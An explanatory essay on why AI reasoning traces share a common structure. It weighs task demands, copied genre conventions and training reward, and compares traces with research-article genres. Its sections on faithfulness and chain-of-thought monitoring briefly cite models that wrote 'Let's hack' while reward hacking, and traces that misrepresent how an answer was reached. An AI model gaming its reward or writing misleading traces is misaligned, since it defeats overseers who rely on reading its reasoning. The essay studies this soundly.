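# Whether the shared structure of AI reasoning traces reflects problem-solving or a learned genre

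## What is a reasoning trace, and what is in dispute about its form?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Many language models will write one if asked to work step by step. Since 2024 companies have also trained reasoning models, which write a long trace by default and do better on mathematics, science and programming as a result. Different models write similar traces, in which they restate the question, plan, try something, doubt it, check it and conclude. It is an open question whether this shape comes from solving problems or from a way of writing that models have learned. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to oversee an AI system by reading its trace.

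Suppose a user asks how many packs of pencils a teacher must buy if she needs 150 pencils, already has 35, and each pack holds 12. A reasoning model might write something like this invented example:

| Text of the trace | Part |
|---|---|
| So the teacher needs 150 pencils, she has 35, and a pack holds 12. | Restating |
| I'll find how many are missing, then divide by 12. | Planning |
| 150 − 35 = 115, and 115 ÷ 12 is about 9.6, so 9 packs. | Calculating |
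| Wait, 9 packs might not be enough. | Doubting |
| 9 × 12 = 108, which is less than 115. 10 × 12 = 120, which covers it. | Checking |
| She needs to buy 10 packs. | Answering |

"Wait" is a reasoning marker, a word that signals doubt, revision or checking. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels real traces in much the same way, using eight kinds of step, including restatement, planning, reasoning, reflection and conclusion, and fourteen kinds of link between steps, such as the link from a result to the plan that starts its verification. Pairs of annotators who labelled 31 traces separately agreed closely on the steps (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can reliably recognise the parts of a trace from the wording. Their agreement doesn't show whether the model did anything at those points that matches the labels. The text of the pencil trace would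 be the same whether "Wait" marked the correction of a real slip or the model had settled on 10 from the start and wrote the slip because traces usually contain one.

### How a model learns to write a trace

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes one more token, adds it to the end and starts again. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the model could recompute from the text anything else that carries over between steps. The paper compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. Later steps can use the 115 in the pencil trace because it is written in the text.

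Training determines which token is likely to come next, and it runs in stages. The Olmo 3 models are a good example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pretraining the model learned to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Mid-training continued this on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. A further step lets the model handle longer texts. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length.

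A base model may still have seen many traces. The Olmo team deliberately included them in mid-training. For one set, the team chose seven skills, including self-awareness, evaluation and backtracking, and designed tasks around them. It then had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write the traces.

The next stage was fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, each pairing a request with a trace and an answer. Two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, generated many of those traces. Training one model on another's text is called distillation, and it passes on the other model's phrasing along with its methods.

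In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own output. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the best-known account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question its model wrote 16 complete outputs, and a program scored each one, mainly on whether the final answer was right. A signal that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. (DeepSeek added a smaller requirement, that the model put its reasoning between set tags.) The training method then compares each output with its group:

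advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The advantage applies to the whole output, so in a successful pencil trace "Wait" gets the same credit as the multiplication. Over many samples, much of the accidental credit cancels out, but not necessarily all of it.

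DeepSeek first applied this directly to a base model, a procedure known as zero-RL, and called the result R1-Zero. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company prepared a starting set of traces to fine-tune on. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that start with understanding the problem and then move to reasoning with reflection and verification. It acknowledges that the resulting vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

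Those choices spread to other models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from a later stage of the same process to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo were trained with the same recipe, and the training of many other models starts with filtered and polished traces from existing models.

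### Activations, probes, faithfulness and monitorability

As a model computes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a particular piece of information from them. For example, a researcher might record the activations at a given point in thousands of traces, pair each record with the answer the model went on to give, and train the classifier to predict that answer. If the probe also succeeds on new traces, the activations at that point contained information about the answer, perhaps long before the answer appeared in the text, though this does not show that the model used it.

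A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Levy and colleagues contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which a trace has if it convinces a reader and presents a valid route to the answer. Their example is a program that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it reaches 42. It needs those numbers to compute 42, but they don't explain how it did so. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would be just as accurate, but the numbers it writes would mislead anyone who read them literally. Levy and colleagues conclude that traces are not faithful explanations. The experiments they cite support the slightly weaker claim that traces sometimes leave out what mattered or contain details the model ignores, so a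 reader cannot rely on them.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can learn what it needs to know about a model's behaviour from what it can observe, here the trace. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, judge it by whether the text helps with a further task, such as spotting misuse. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a second model rate each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person can follow it unaided), then combine the two ratings. When they trained an open OpenAI model to write shorter traces, its average combined rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

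A trace can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A trace has high coverage if its written steps would suffice to reach the answer, even if the model got there some other way. A very incomplete trace can still reveal that a model is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites misbehaving models that had written "Let's hack" in their traces.

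### Do the traces count as reasoning?

Researchers disagree about this, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports several of their positions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says "the model is reasoning like a human would". He attributes earlier negative results from Apple to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the traces "mumblings". His working hypothesis is that they fill the model's input with text that makes it more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, much as people mutter to jog their memory. His lab replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task.

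William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, who co-wrote a study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps, sees no guarantee that a trace means anything. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. Weiyan Shi urges caution because she and her colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the steps in several open models had minimal causal effect on the answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing traces improves results, but says the text is not necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, cares about whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, not what that ability is called. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute worries that valuing readable traces too highly keeps researchers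 from exploring better methods.

These people are partly answering different questions. A model could work through a problem in writing and still pad the working with sentences that do nothing, so Bubeck and Shi could both be right. The dots show what is possible under the right conditions, but they don't show that ordinary models use their words in the same way. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside researchers mostly experiment on open and often smaller ones. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative findings from such models may not apply to the newest products.

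### Three explanations and five tests

Why traces look alike is a narrower question than whether models reason, and an easier one to test.

On the task explanation, the problems require these steps of any solver. A solver who can hold only a little in mind has to write down intermediate results, and one who makes mistakes has to check. Korbak and colleagues argue more technically that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. This is a good reason to write down an intermediate result such as 115, but not to write "Hmm".

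According to the copying explanation, models were trained on a great many traces and learned to reproduce their conventions, as a student learns the layout of a laboratory report. Scholars of genre study how such conventions organize a text regardless of its subject.

According to the reward explanation, training rewards a style. Developers may intend this, as when they penalise length, but it can also happen by accident. Korbak and colleagues note that people who rate answers may also see the traces, and that their tastes can then influence the reward.

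All three can be true of the same trace. The need to check 9 × 12 may come from the task, the word "Wait" from other models' traces, and the number of times it turns up from reward. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found a history of this sort in one Olmo 3 model, where "wait" was almost absent after pretraining, common after mid-training and more common still after reinforcement learning. Even so, each explanation on its own predicts different results on five tests:

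| Test | Task demands the form | Models copied the form | Reward favours the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it arise independently? | Yes, even in models that share no traces | No, it appears once traces enter the training text | It appears wherever the reward is similar |
| Does it change with the task? | Yes, along with the steps each task needs | Little; doubts and checks turn up where they have no use | It follows what the reward favoured for each kind of task |
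| What happens if someone removes or alters it? | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds when stock phrases go | Accuracy holds, but any score for style falls |
| Does it track internal states? | Yes; "wait" goes with a shift that a probe can detect | Weakly; phrases come by habit | Only as far as the reward depended on it |
| What if the reward changes? | Needed steps survive while right answers still count | It persists until new training overwrites it | It shifts with the reward |

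Each of these tests has a confound. Independently developed traces are hard to find, because Olmo 3 learned from traces by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek models, and other developers followed DeepSeek's recipe. Similar traces from such models therefore don't count as separate discoveries. Removing text from a trace gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which may be enough to lower accuracy.

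Variation between tasks can also mislead. *DeepSeek-R1* prints sample training traces for a competition mathematics problem, a programming exercise and a short comic poem about tentacles, and all three contain "Hmm", which looks like habit. But for sums as simple as 1 + 1, DeepSeek kept the traces short by prompting a model with examples that showed brief working and no doubts. A model trained on both kinds of trace would write more for harder problems, as the task explanation predicts, but it would be copying that difference from its training data.

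If a form spreads when a model is rewarded for right answers, that fits the task explanation as well as the reward explanation, because useful steps also lead to right answers. A reward for style alone can separate the two. DeepSeek tried one on a small distilled model, rewarding it for the share of words in its trace that belonged to the target language. The model mixed languages more and more during training without this reward, but kept to one language with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Reward could therefore shape at least one feature of style, keeping to a single language, that the problems did not require.

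## How does a genre give texts the same structure whatever their content?

The copying explanation treats the trace as a genre, a recognised kind of text whose conventions a writer can learn and apply to any subject. Anyone who has read a few wedding invitations or laboratory reports can predict most parts of the next one without knowing the couple or the experiment.

The introduction to a research article is a well-studied example. The best-known account comes from the linguist John Swales, whose 1990 book *Genre Analysis* divides an introduction into moves. A move is a stretch of text that does one conventional job, such as pointing out a gap in earlier research, and a writer carries it out through smaller steps.

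### Three moves in a research introduction

Swales called his model Create a Research Space, or CARS. UMass' teaching page *Typical Research Genre Structure* lists all its steps. In the first move, the writer establishes a territory by claiming that the topic is important, making general statements about it, reviewing earlier research, or a combination of these. *The CARS Model* (Kelly, 2018) explains that a writer who claims importance is asking readers to accept that the study belongs to a field that matters or is already well established.

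In the second move the writer establishes a niche, meaning room for new work. The writer does this by disputing an earlier claim, pointing out a gap, raising a question or continuing a line of research. In the third move the writer occupies the niche, first by stating a purpose or announcing the study, then by giving the main findings and outlining the rest of the article.

Here are two invented introductions, one about frogs and one about eighteenth-century theatres:

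| Move | Step | Frogs | Theatres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a territory | Claim importance | Road salt is a major threat to freshwater life. | Ticket prices are central to the history of the theatre. |
| | Generalise | It washes into ponds in spring, when frogs lay their eggs. | Most theatres charged more for a box than for a bench. |
| | Review earlier research | Several studies have measured its effect on tadpoles. | Several historians have compared the prices on playbills. |
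| Establish a niche | Point out a gap | However, few have looked at its effect on eggs. | However, few have asked what people actually paid. |
| Occupy the niche | Announce the study | We raised eggs at four levels of salt. | This article examines one theatre's account books. |
| | Give the main findings | At the highest level, half as many hatched. | A third of the seats sold for less than the printed price. |
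| | Outline the article | We describe the ponds first, then the hatching rates. | The first part describes the books, the second the discounts. |

A reader could label both columns without understanding either subject, but couldn't tell from the labels how the research came about. The frog paper's introduction would read the same whether the researcher started from the gap in the literature or noticed dead eggs in a roadside ditch and looked for a gap afterwards.

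A guide on MERLOT, a site for teaching materials, attributes the match between the two texts to two kinds of competition. Researchers have to make room for their work in a crowded field and then attract readers to it. Both pressures are as strong for research on frogs as for research on theatres. In a passage of his book that Schneider reproduces, Swales argues that a genre's purpose shapes the structure of its texts and limits what writers can say and how. Texts in a genre also resemble one another in style, content and intended audience, and one that meets every expectation counts as a prototype.

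The moves also fit real papers whose authors cannot have been following Swales's book. In *Contexts of scientific discourse*, a chapter of their book *Opening Pandora's Box*, the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) reprint the introductions to two biochemistry papers, whose main authors they call Leman and Spender. Leman begins with a "long held assumption" about how cells make ATP, which supplies them with energy. He then presents recent results that challenge the assumption, explains why the obvious test is difficult, and announces experiments with a chemical that may avoid the difficulty. Spender begins with a hypothesis about how many protons cross a membrane, notes that the evidence comes mainly from one type of experiment, and announces a second method, which gives the same ratio of 2.0.

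Leman's second move is clearly a counter-claim, but Spender's could be a gap or the continuation of a tradition. Such ambiguous cases affect any count of how often each step occurs, because the totals depend on how the analyst classifies them. Two papers from one field are also too few to establish a frequency. UMass describes the moves as frequent, so a single introduction without a niche would not refute the model. Only counts over many articles can distinguish a strong convention from a weak one.

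### Genre as a response to a situation

Swales's moves describe the parts of a text, but Carolyn Miller, a rhetoric scholar at North Carolina State University, had argued in "Genre as Social Action" (1984) that shared parts are not enough to make a genre. She wrote that a sound definition must centre "on the action it is used to accomplish" (quoted in Genre Across Borders' *Composition Studies*). In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, she summarises a genre as a typical response to a recurring situation. For example, wedding invitations settle into a form because couples repeatedly need to tell their guests the date and place.

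Miller came to this view by studying environmental impact statements, which a US law of 1969 required federal agencies to write before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 1975 agencies had produced about 10,000 of them, with the same name, the same legal function and obvious similarities in form and content. Miller nevertheless concluded that the early statements were not a genre, because their scientific, legal and administrative demands conflicted and readers could not make out a coherent action in them. By the end of 1977 opponents had filed 938 lawsuits under the law.

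Miller and her student Dawn Shepherd first studied the blog as a single genre of self-disclosure. Five years later they compared personal blogs with blogs on public affairs. Both kinds had short dated entries, newest first, with links and commentary, but people wrote personal blogs to express themselves and public affairs blogs to take part in politics. Miller and Shepherd concluded that the blog was a medium that could carry several genres.

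If texts can share a form without sharing an action, as in these cases, then even a strong likeness between traces doesn't make them one genre in Miller's sense. The trace may be more like the blog, one format that serves different actions. A model might use it to work out a sum for one user and draft a poem for the next.

### When the form misreports the thinking

The frog researcher who found the gap afterwards has written a slightly misleading introduction. Peter Medawar, who won the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1960, thought that scientific papers usually mislead in this way. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, Medawar (1964) complained that the scientific paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing facts.

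The paper Medawar described has an introduction, a review of earlier work, methods, results and a discussion, in that order. In the results section the authors present facts without comment, as if they had collected them with no ideas in mind, and they interpret them only in the discussion. Medawar traced this order to a belief in induction, the idea that general laws emerge from unprejudiced observation.

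Medawar had three objections to that belief. Past experience biases every observation. Discovering an idea and proving it are separate acts in science, although in a deduction they can be the same. And a generalisation that goes beyond the observations contains information that cannot be deduced from them. He said real research starts with a guess. The guess determines which experiments are worth doing and which observations matter, and rigorous logic enters only when the scientist tests it. He therefore wanted scientific papers to begin with the discussion.

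In a remark collected by Today in Science History, he includes mathematics too, calling deduction in mathematical writing and induction in scientific papers "the postures we choose to be seen in when the curtain goes up". An orderly derivation can be valid and still give a false idea of how its author found it.

Medawar admitted that he was exaggerating, and he did not compare any particular paper with the work behind it. Gilbert and Mulkay did, by interviewing Leman and Spender about the research in their papers. In Leman's paper, results from "several laboratories" suggest a new model of how cells make ATP, and the authors propose a critical test. In the interview, Leman said that the head of his laboratory had the idea while looking over old data and came running into a seminar to explain it: "It took him about 30 seconds to sell it to me." The group then designed experiments because of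 the model, but the paper cites the results of those experiments as the model's source. The "several laboratories" seem to have been two at most, and Leman had worked in one of them.

Nothing in Spender's paper suggests that anyone disputed the earlier measurements, but in the interview Spender said that some scientists doubted whether the protons moved at all. Medawar had accepted the methods section as "OK", but Spender was more critical. The section is meant to let other laboratories repeat the work. Spender said this was impossible, because so much depends on manual skill, the local water and other things that the authors take for granted. The group kept its mitochondria in mannitol, a sugar alcohol, because somebody in Japan had done so ten years earlier.

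Gilbert and Mulkay describe two ways of talking about research. In the empiricist repertoire, which dominates the papers, the facts seem to force the conclusion on any competent scientist. In the contingent repertoire, which scientists add in interviews, the conclusion also depends on hunches, skills and personal ties. Gilbert and Mulkay don't treat the interviews as the true story, because an interview is a social setting too, and they noticed both scientists slipping back into empiricist language halfway through an explanation. They also say that it would take many more papers, from other fields, to show how general the pattern is. Their result is narrower than Medawar's charge but better supported. It shows that the same person can give two very different accounts of the same work, and that the setting strongly influences which one they give. This is a reason to be cautious about asking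 a model to explain its own trace, since the explanation would be another text produced in a particular setting.

Whether "fraud" is the right word depends on what a paper is for. *Opening Pandora's Box* leaves that question to the scientists, but philosophers have a standard answer. *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories* goes back to Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, or how someone came to a result, and the context of justification, or how they can show that it holds. Papers replace the researchers' actual steps with ones that readers can check. The pencil trace works as a justification in the same way, because its multiplication shows that 9 packs are too few, however the model arrived at 10.

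Readers in the field can also allow for the conventions. Leman said of the impersonal style that "everybody knows what's going on", and Spender spoke of reading between the lines. Outsiders are more likely to be misled. The immunologist John Tregoning, who largely sides with Medawar, observes that the data in a paper's first figure often come from the last experiment. In *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (2026), he also reports a concern that this format gives students a false picture of research.

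### Can a learned form be a way of thinking?

A form that misrepresents thinking may still be useful. Devitt (2000) points out that conventions began as purposeful acts and still serve a purpose. Writers divide laboratory reports into sections, for example, because this helps readers find what they need.

Some conventions help the writer as well. A researcher who has to fill the niche in an introduction must search for a gap, and may discover that someone has already done the study. Bazerman generalizes this in *Genre and Cognitive Development*, arguing that a genre gives writers a problem space to work in, the form a solution should take, and some tools for reaching it. Harder problems are more likely to change how the writer thinks.

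The evidence comes mostly from schools. Bazerman discusses a review by Perry Klein, who found four proposals for how writing might help people learn. Writers may discover a thought by putting it into words, or see the next step by rereading what they have written. The genre may lead them to look for certain information and connect it. Or they may clarify an idea by reworking it for a distant reader. Klein found some evidence for each proposal and the most for genre, although Bazerman notes that the studies compared very broad types of writing, such as answering study questions, which improved recall, and writing essays, which helped students connect ideas.

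A later meta-analysis of 48 studies, also in Bazerman's review, found that writing tasks had small positive effects on school achievement at every level except grades 6 to 8, where the effect was negative. The effects were larger when the task asked students to reflect on their own understanding, such as what confused them. This reflection is the closest thing in this research to the doubting step in a trace. But the meta-analysis didn't compare particular genres, and small average gains among schoolchildren are weak evidence for a theory about how genres organise thought.

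Bazerman's distinction between rehearsing a form and making it part of one's thinking is more useful here. He takes it from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Learners first practise a new tool as a separate task, and it changes how they do other things only later. Bazerman has met fluent writers who can complete grammar exercises correctly but can't use grammar to fix their own sentences. When he asks them to consider a different construction, they reply "What I am trying to say is" and repeat the sentence.

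This suggests that a model may have learned the form of a trace from other texts and also use it to solve problems, a possibility that the three explanations in their simple forms leave out. In long division, for example, children copy a conventional layout from their teacher, one that differs between countries, and use it to work out the answer.

If that is right, proof that a model picked up "wait" from another model's traces would not show that the word does nothing, just as learning long division from a teacher does not show that long division does nothing. The test of independent origin from the previous section is therefore less conclusive, because it can reveal where a form came from, but a copied form may still be necessary for solving the problem.

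A child doing long division can get the answer from a calculator and fill in the layout afterwards, and the page will look the same as if the child had worked it out. Even when the child does the work, some marks matter more than others. A child who loses track of the remainders will get stuck, while one who forgets to rule the lines probably won't. So the dispute becomes about what each part of the form does on a particular occasion, rather than where the form came from.

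The position makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If a move is part of a method, removing or changing it should alter what follows, at least on problems that are too hard to solve without it. A model that writes "Wait, let me check" and then repeats its answer resembles Bazerman's students with their sentences. If it goes on to multiply 9 by 12 and changes its answer as a result, the check helped determine the answer. But the model might have done the multiplication without writing "Wait", and finding out takes an experiment.

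### What genre analysis can show about a trace

An analyst can divide traces into moves, as Lee and colleagues did with their graphs of steps and links, and check which moves recur across models and subjects and in what order. This can reveal conventions. For example, if a model restates a one-line sum as regularly as a long and confusing problem, habit explains the restating better than need does. A list of the usual moves also makes unusual traces easier to spot.

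Such an analysis cannot identify the process that produced the text. The frog introduction would be the same whether or not there had been dead eggs in the ditch, and Leman's orderly paper followed a burst of excitement. Even if traces resembled the speech of people thinking aloud, that would not be enough to show that both come from the same kind of process.

Traces also lack much of the social setting that explains other genres, since a model doesn't have to establish a place for its work in a field or persuade readers. Still, a text can follow conventions without an obvious audience. Bazerman, in *Genre as Social Action*, notes that people use received language even when reflecting on their own lives. Traces have also had some readers, including DeepSeek's annotators and the model itself, which works from its own earlier words.

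A discourse community, the group whose shared work keeps a genre going, is harder to find. *The Concept of Discourse Community* (Swales, 1990) sets strict conditions for one. Its members must share public goals, communicate with one another to exchange information and feedback, and have genres and a specialised vocabulary, and enough of them must be experts. Models that write traces have a recognisable vocabulary and perhaps a genre, but no public goals of their own. Distillation passes text from one model to another, but the model that wrote it normally gets no feedback.

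In *Reflections on the concept of discourse community*, Swales later criticised his concept as too static and idealised. He relaxed the first condition, so that a community's goals need only be discoverable and its members may recognise them only in part. This allows the concept to cover university departments whose members quarrel, but the members must still have goals.

Swales's 1990 chapter has a closer parallel, the Cafe Owner Problem. Several café owners do the same job, have similar customers and write similar messages, but they work long hours and never meet. Swales concluded that they are not a discourse community. The writing scholar Patricia Bizzell disagreed, because people likely to run cafés in a given neighbourhood may share language habits from their class or ethnic background.

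The owners' messages might be alike because the owners do the same work, or because they learned to write from the same sort of people. The messages alone would not show which. It would help to find an owner who has the same customers but learned to write from different people. Among models, that would be one that faces the same problems but has never trained on another model's traces.

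## How similar are the traces of different models?

How similar reasoning traces are depends on what a researcher counts. Two traces of the same problem may have hardly a sentence in common but still follow the same order of restating the problem, planning, calculating and checking. Traces may also share a phrase such as "let me check" but continue quite differently after it. The largest studies therefore label each sentence by its function and compare the labels.

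### Labels for steps and links

ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues' scheme, turns a trace into a graph in which the points are steps and arrows run from earlier steps to the later ones that depend on them or respond to them. A step is usually a sentence, but the annotators split a sentence if its halves serve different purposes, as in "So x is 17, but I'd better check."

There are eight kinds of step. Planning announces what comes next, reasoning derives something new from earlier steps, and reflection gives an opinion or feeling about them, such as "This is confusing." The other five are special kinds of reasoning: a fact recalled from outside the problem, a restatement, an assumption that may be false, an example, and a conclusion, meaning any answer to the question, whether provisional or final. The fourteen kinds of link fall into four groups:

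| Group | Link | What it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving a step | infer | A premise and its result |
| | execute | A plan and the step that carries it out |
| | restate | A statement and its repetition |
| | elaborate-fact | A general fact and a more specific one |
| | exemplify | An idea and an example of it |
| Making a plan | proceed | A step and the plan it prompts |
| | verify | A step and the plan to check it |
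| | decompose | A plan and one of its parts |
| | backtrack | A plan and the alternative that replaces it |
| Judging a step | positive | A step and approval of it |
| | negative | A step and rejection of it |
| | uncertain | A step and uncertainty about it |
| Comparing claims | support | Two steps that reach the same claim separately |
| | attack | A claim and a later step that contradicts or corrects it |

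In the pencil trace, "so 9 packs" is a provisional conclusion. An "uncertain" link joins it to the reflection "Wait, 9 packs might not be enough," and an "attack" link joins it to the multiplication that corrects it. If the model had written "Wait, yes, 9 packs is fine," the link to the reflection would have been "positive". The scheme can therefore distinguish two uses of "wait" that a word count would treat as the same.

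The 31 hand-labelled traces all came from one model, an early version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, working on mathematics, physics and chemistry. Agreement on the links was 0.92, even higher than on the steps. The test slightly favoured the scheme, because four of its designers did the labelling and one of them had already divided the traces into steps.

Lee and colleagues gave the same 252 questions to five models: 30 problems from a mathematics competition, 198 difficult science questions and 24 debate topics, such as whether to ban flag burning. Three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B) and two were ordinary ones (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). The resulting 1,260 traces had about 247,700 steps, too many to label by hand, so Google's Gemini models labelled them. Against the hand-labelled traces, the best Gemini model for each task scored 0.865 on the steps and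 0.646 on the links, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrong labels lower the score. One of the team then corrected 30 of the Gemini graphs, and the corrected versions matched the originals much more closely, at 0.87 on the links, but people who start from a machine's labels tend to leave doubtful ones unchanged.

### How far apart two models are

To compare two models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets, each consisting of a step, a link and the step it leads to. Reasoning–verify–planning, for example, is a result followed by a plan to check it. Each model has a certain share of each triplet, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such sets of shares are. Call the shares P and Q, and their average M. Then

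divergence = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)

where D(P, M) is the sum, over all categories, of p × ln(p ÷ m).

Suppose there are only two categories, checking and calculating. One model's text is 50% checking and 50% calculating, and another's is 25% and 75%. The average is 37.5% and 62.5%, so

- D(P, M) = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.375) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.625) ≈ 0.032
- D(Q, M) = 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.375) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.625) ≈ 0.035

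and the divergence is about 0.034. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and about 0.69 if the models had no category in common.

The two companies' models, Qwen and DeepSeek, became much more alike when they became reasoning models. The divergence between the ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, was 0.083, while the divergence between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, was 0.010. Lee and colleagues don't state which logarithm they used, but the first figure is about eight times the second in any base. If they used natural logarithms, 0.083 is the distance between a 50/50 split and a 13/87 split, and 0.010 is the distance between 50/50 and 36/64.

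Some of that contrast may be due to length. QwQ wrote an average of 456 steps for a competition problem, and Qwen2.5 wrote 29 for a debate topic. Shares estimated from short texts are noisier, and noise raises the measured divergence, so the ordinary models may look further apart than they are. Comparing equally long samples would show how much this matters. The result also doesn't show that the two reasoning models arrived at their form independently.

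The measure also ignores the order of a trace from start to finish. Two models could have the same triplets in the same proportions, with one checking as it goes and the other leaving every check to the end. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that when a model answered the same question correctly in two languages, the traces could be very similar overall while the individual steps and their order differed. This happened in all 21 language pairs, and also between two traces in English.

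### Differences between tasks

Lee and colleagues also plotted each combination of model and task as a point, with points closer together if their triplets were similar. The points clustered mainly by task. In debates, models often went straight from one plan to the next as they listed their arguments. Competition mathematics had more long chains of deduction, and on science questions models more often reached an answer, worked it out again and got the same one.

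The task explanation predicts this variation between tasks, because a proof and a debate need different steps. But the genre explanation fits it equally well, because people learn different conventions for proofs and debating speeches, and models are trained on plenty of both. Traces would then carry several genres, as blogs do in Miller and Shepherd's account. Variation between tasks therefore can't decide between the explanations unless we also know which steps each task needs.

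*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that by comparing traces from mathematics and creative writing. Claude labelled the traces of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in five categories. The mathematics traces contained a lot of verification and backtracking, while the writing traces consisted mostly of setting subgoals and contained few checks. Reasoning also helped far less with writing. Reasoning first raised one Qwen3 model's score from 24.6% to 73.9% on a mathematics competition, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on a writing benchmark.

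To test whether checking could improve writing, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on traces to which they had added reflection and revision. Its writing score rose from 71.8 to 80.7. Ordinary distillation reached 78.8, so the added steps may account for only about two points, and another language model assigned the scores. Still, the result hints that the models left out something useful when they didn't check their writing. Habit or reward would explain that omission better than a lack of need.

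### The course of a whole trace

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the order that triplets miss. Li and colleagues collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models' attempts at the same 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They labelled the sentences using a scheme that Alan Schoenfeld developed by watching people solve problems. His seven episodes are reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring, and the paper adds an eighth, answering. Implementing means carrying out a calculation or construction. Exploring is tentative ("maybe", "suspect"), while monitoring is a comment on how the work is going ("confusing", "messy").

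GPT-5 labelled the sentences. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 86% of a test set of 7,067 sentences, and its most common mistake was labelling analysis as implementation.

Li and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and found three phases in the reasoning models' traces. Reading, analysis and planning came mostly at the start, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification rose steadily towards the end. Monitoring was most common at the start and the end, and answering came last. Li and colleagues call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat".

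Some of this order is unavoidable. A solver has to read a problem before working on it and can't check a result before getting one. The curves are also averages, which can look smooth even if few individual traces follow them closely. The shares of text in each episode are better evidence of a common form, because nothing obliges a model to spend a tenth of its text on checking. This table gives some of them:

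| Text | Analysing | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, trace and answer | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| Small model distilled from R1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| Larger model distilled from R1 (32 billion parameters) | 25% | 36% | 11% | 11% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, trace and answer | 28% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, trace and answer | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
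| Qwen3-32B in ordinary mode | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model | 23% | 46% | 1% | 3% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, final answer only | 32% | 35% | 1% | 5% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, final answer only | 28% | 52% | 0.4% | 7% |

Exploring made up 9% to 14% of the text from each of the seven open reasoning models in the study, but no more than 3% for each of the five ordinary models.

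Distilled models keep their teacher's profile even when they are hundreds of times smaller, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the models that were not distilled from R1 are about as close to it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from R1, calculated from the shares of all eight episodes, is about 0.004 for its smallest student, 0.003 for Qwen3-32B and 0.002 for Phi-4-Reasoning. This measure is therefore too coarse to show which models learned from which.

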